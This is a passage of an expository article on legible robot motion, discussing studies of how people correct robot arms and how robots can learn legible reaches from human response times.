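With the invented numbers from the tea example, a person who needed to infer which cup the robot was reaching for would choose the wide path about 55% of the time. Someone who already knew would have $w=0$ and choose it 33% of the time. A designer who asked the second person would wrongly conclude that people making tea want direct reaches.

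Distinguishing a 55% preference from a coin toss would take more than 400 answers, or about two days at the rate Tian and colleagues report. Fewer answers would be enough if the clips differed more obviously in legibility.

When the clip stops, the person also can't act on what they have inferred. They might enjoy guessing, or prefer whichever robot they guessed correctly. A small reward for correct early guesses would make the test more like real work.

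### What people correct, and what they let pass

Someone supervising a robot has reason to infer its goal early, because they have to step in before it makes a mistake. The robot could then learn from each correction. But how people correct a robot also depends on how well it has performed so far. Wang and colleagues found this in a January 2025 study in which 60 people corrected a robot arm as it put coloured shapes into holes.

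Each participant watched 64 attempts. Without help, the more competent robot would have succeeded 75% of the time and the less competent one 25%. Each robot's motion was legible, predictable or deliberately illegible, which meant starting towards holes it wasn't going to use. Ten people experienced each of the six combinations of competence and motion. They believed that the robot was learning from them and that its successes would earn them extra money, but it followed a fixed plan, and everyone received the full amount.

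| Measure | Less competent robot | More competent robot |
|---|---|---|
| Failures that people didn't correct | 11.3% | 2.8% |
| Successes that people corrected anyway | 2.0% | 9.8% |
| Average time to first correction, legible motion | 14.8 seconds | 13.6 seconds |
| Average time to first correction, predictable motion | 14.3 seconds | 13.5 seconds |

Wang and colleagues had expected the opposite pattern, with people trusting the competent robot more and correcting it later. They suggest that people held the competent robot to a higher standard and gave the less competent one the benefit of the doubt. Fatigue may also explain the missed corrections, since the less competent robot needed correcting three times as often.

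They had also expected legible motion to bring earlier corrections, and found no evidence that it did.

Many learning methods treat a lack of correction as approval. The table suggests that this is risky when the robot often fails. The less competent robot was heading for failure in 48 of its 64 attempts. People let about five of those pass, along with nearly all of the 16 good ones, so about a quarter of the attempts they left alone were failures. For the more competent robot, the share was about 1%.

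Wang and colleagues report 4% and 7% instead, and conclude that a lack of correction is a less reliable sign of approval when the robot is *competent*. Those figures don't fit the rates in the table, which roughly match the study's total of about 1,950 corrections, so their conclusion looks doubtful.

Corrections are also a poor way to learn about legibility in this task. Participants wanted each shape in the right hole, so a direct but ambiguous reach to that hole gave them no reason to push. If a robot estimated its predictability from how often people intervened, as Pagliarani and colleagues propose, the same path could count as more or less expected depending on the robot's record.

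Legibility did seem to affect the link between how hard people pushed the arm and how precisely they moved it to the right place. People who pushed harder were generally slightly more precise, but for the less competent robot, this link was weaker with legible than with predictable motion ($p=.0075$). Wang and colleagues suggest making such a robot predictable to encourage precise corrections. But the test treated every correction as independent, although many came from the same person, so the p-value is probably too low.

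### Rewarding the shared task

A robot can also learn from how quickly people respond to it. In *Learning Legible Motion from Human–Robot Interactions* (Busch, Grizou and colleagues, 2017), 30 people pressed buttons with a humanoid robot. The robot reached for a coloured button, and the person pressed one of the same colour as soon as they felt confident which button the robot was reaching for. The robot's reward was for completing the joint task quickly and successfully, and included no term for legibility.

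The robot's motion became more legible anyway. If its reach was ambiguous, the person either waited, which took time, or guessed, which risked an error. A reach that showed the goal early avoided both. *Facilitating Intention Prediction for Humans by Optimizing Robot Motions*, an earlier, 2015 version of the work, reports the same effect in two experiments.

This method avoids the known-goal problem because people respond before they can be certain of the goal. Their response times show which movements they understand, even if they couldn't describe those movements and have no opinion about how far an arm should swing. Response times measure what helps people rather than which robot they would choose, but they are a reasonable guide to preference because people in the tea experiment mostly preferred the robot they found easiest to work with.

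But the reward has to depend on the person's time. In the tea experiment, where the robot was the slower partner, a reward for finishing each order quickly would not have encouraged legible motion.

Hoang Dinh, Oguz and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptation and Transfer of Robot Motion Policies for Close Proximity Human-Robot Interaction*, extended the method to people and robots reaching into the same space. Their robot starts with a straight reach to each of three goals and tries five slightly different versions of each. Each version $k$ gets a cost $C_k$, which is higher if the person responds slowly or chooses the wrong target. The robot then averages the five versions, giving each one the weight

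$$P_k=\frac{e^{-C_k/\lambda}}{\sum_j e^{-C_j/\lambda}},$$

so the versions that people read most easily count most. It repeats this ten times. The constant $\lambda$ controls how strongly the average favours the cheapest versions.

The cost also penalised jerky motion and rewarded keeping the paths to different goals apart. This makes the results weaker evidence than Busch and colleagues' that legibility emerges without anyone asking for it, but they give a better idea of how much people gain.

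In virtual reality, 15 people's response times fell by about 13% over the ten updates. Some of this could have been practice, so Hoang Dinh and colleagues had 14 other people work with both the learning robot and one that always reached straight for the goal. Response times fell by about 10% with the learning robot and 4.5% with the other. The researchers conclude that practice played no significant part, but judging by these figures, it could account for nearly half the improvement. On a physical arm, ten people's times fell by 19%, but without a comparison robot, we can't tell how much of that was practice.

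The movements the robot learned also differed between people. With three goals side by side, the paths to the outer goals generally curved outwards and the middle one stayed near the centre, much like the paths a legibility planner would produce. With the goals stacked vertically, one path bent left, another bent right and the third stayed near the middle, but which path led to which goal varied from person to person. Each person and robot seem to have developed their own convention. A newcomer might have to learn it, although Busch and colleagues found that motion optimised for one person was also more legible to others.

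### What the learning costs people

Each participant in Hoang Dinh and colleagues' virtual-reality experiment did 30 practice reaches, then 150 more while the robot learned. The session with the physical arm took about half an hour. Hoang Dinh and colleagues describe 150 reaches as comparable to the number Busch and colleagues used, which would mean roughly 4,500 reaches across that study's 30 participants.

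Half an hour is much less than a day of ranking clips, but it covered only one arrangement of three goals. People also did better with the non-learning, straight-reaching robot during the first few updates, because the learning robot was still trying out movements they found hard to read.

Movements a robot learned for one arrangement of goals can help it in another. Hoang Dinh and colleagues used the movements learned with 18 people to predict a good starting path for a new arrangement, based on the distances and angles between the goals. Response times then fell by about 20% over ten updates, compared with 10% for a robot that started from scratch. Only six people worked with each robot, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

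A visuomotor policy would be much harder to train this way. Hoang Dinh and colleagues' robot adjusted about 15 numbers for each goal, while the diffusion policy that Jacquet Crétides and colleagues used has about 70 million parameters. A few hundred response times can't set that many directly. The robot could instead use them to label each reach as good or bad, depending on how soon the person understood it, and a method such as KTO could fine-tune the policy on those labels. The person would only have to do their own part of the job, but they would have to put up with some confusing reaches because the robot needs bad examples too.
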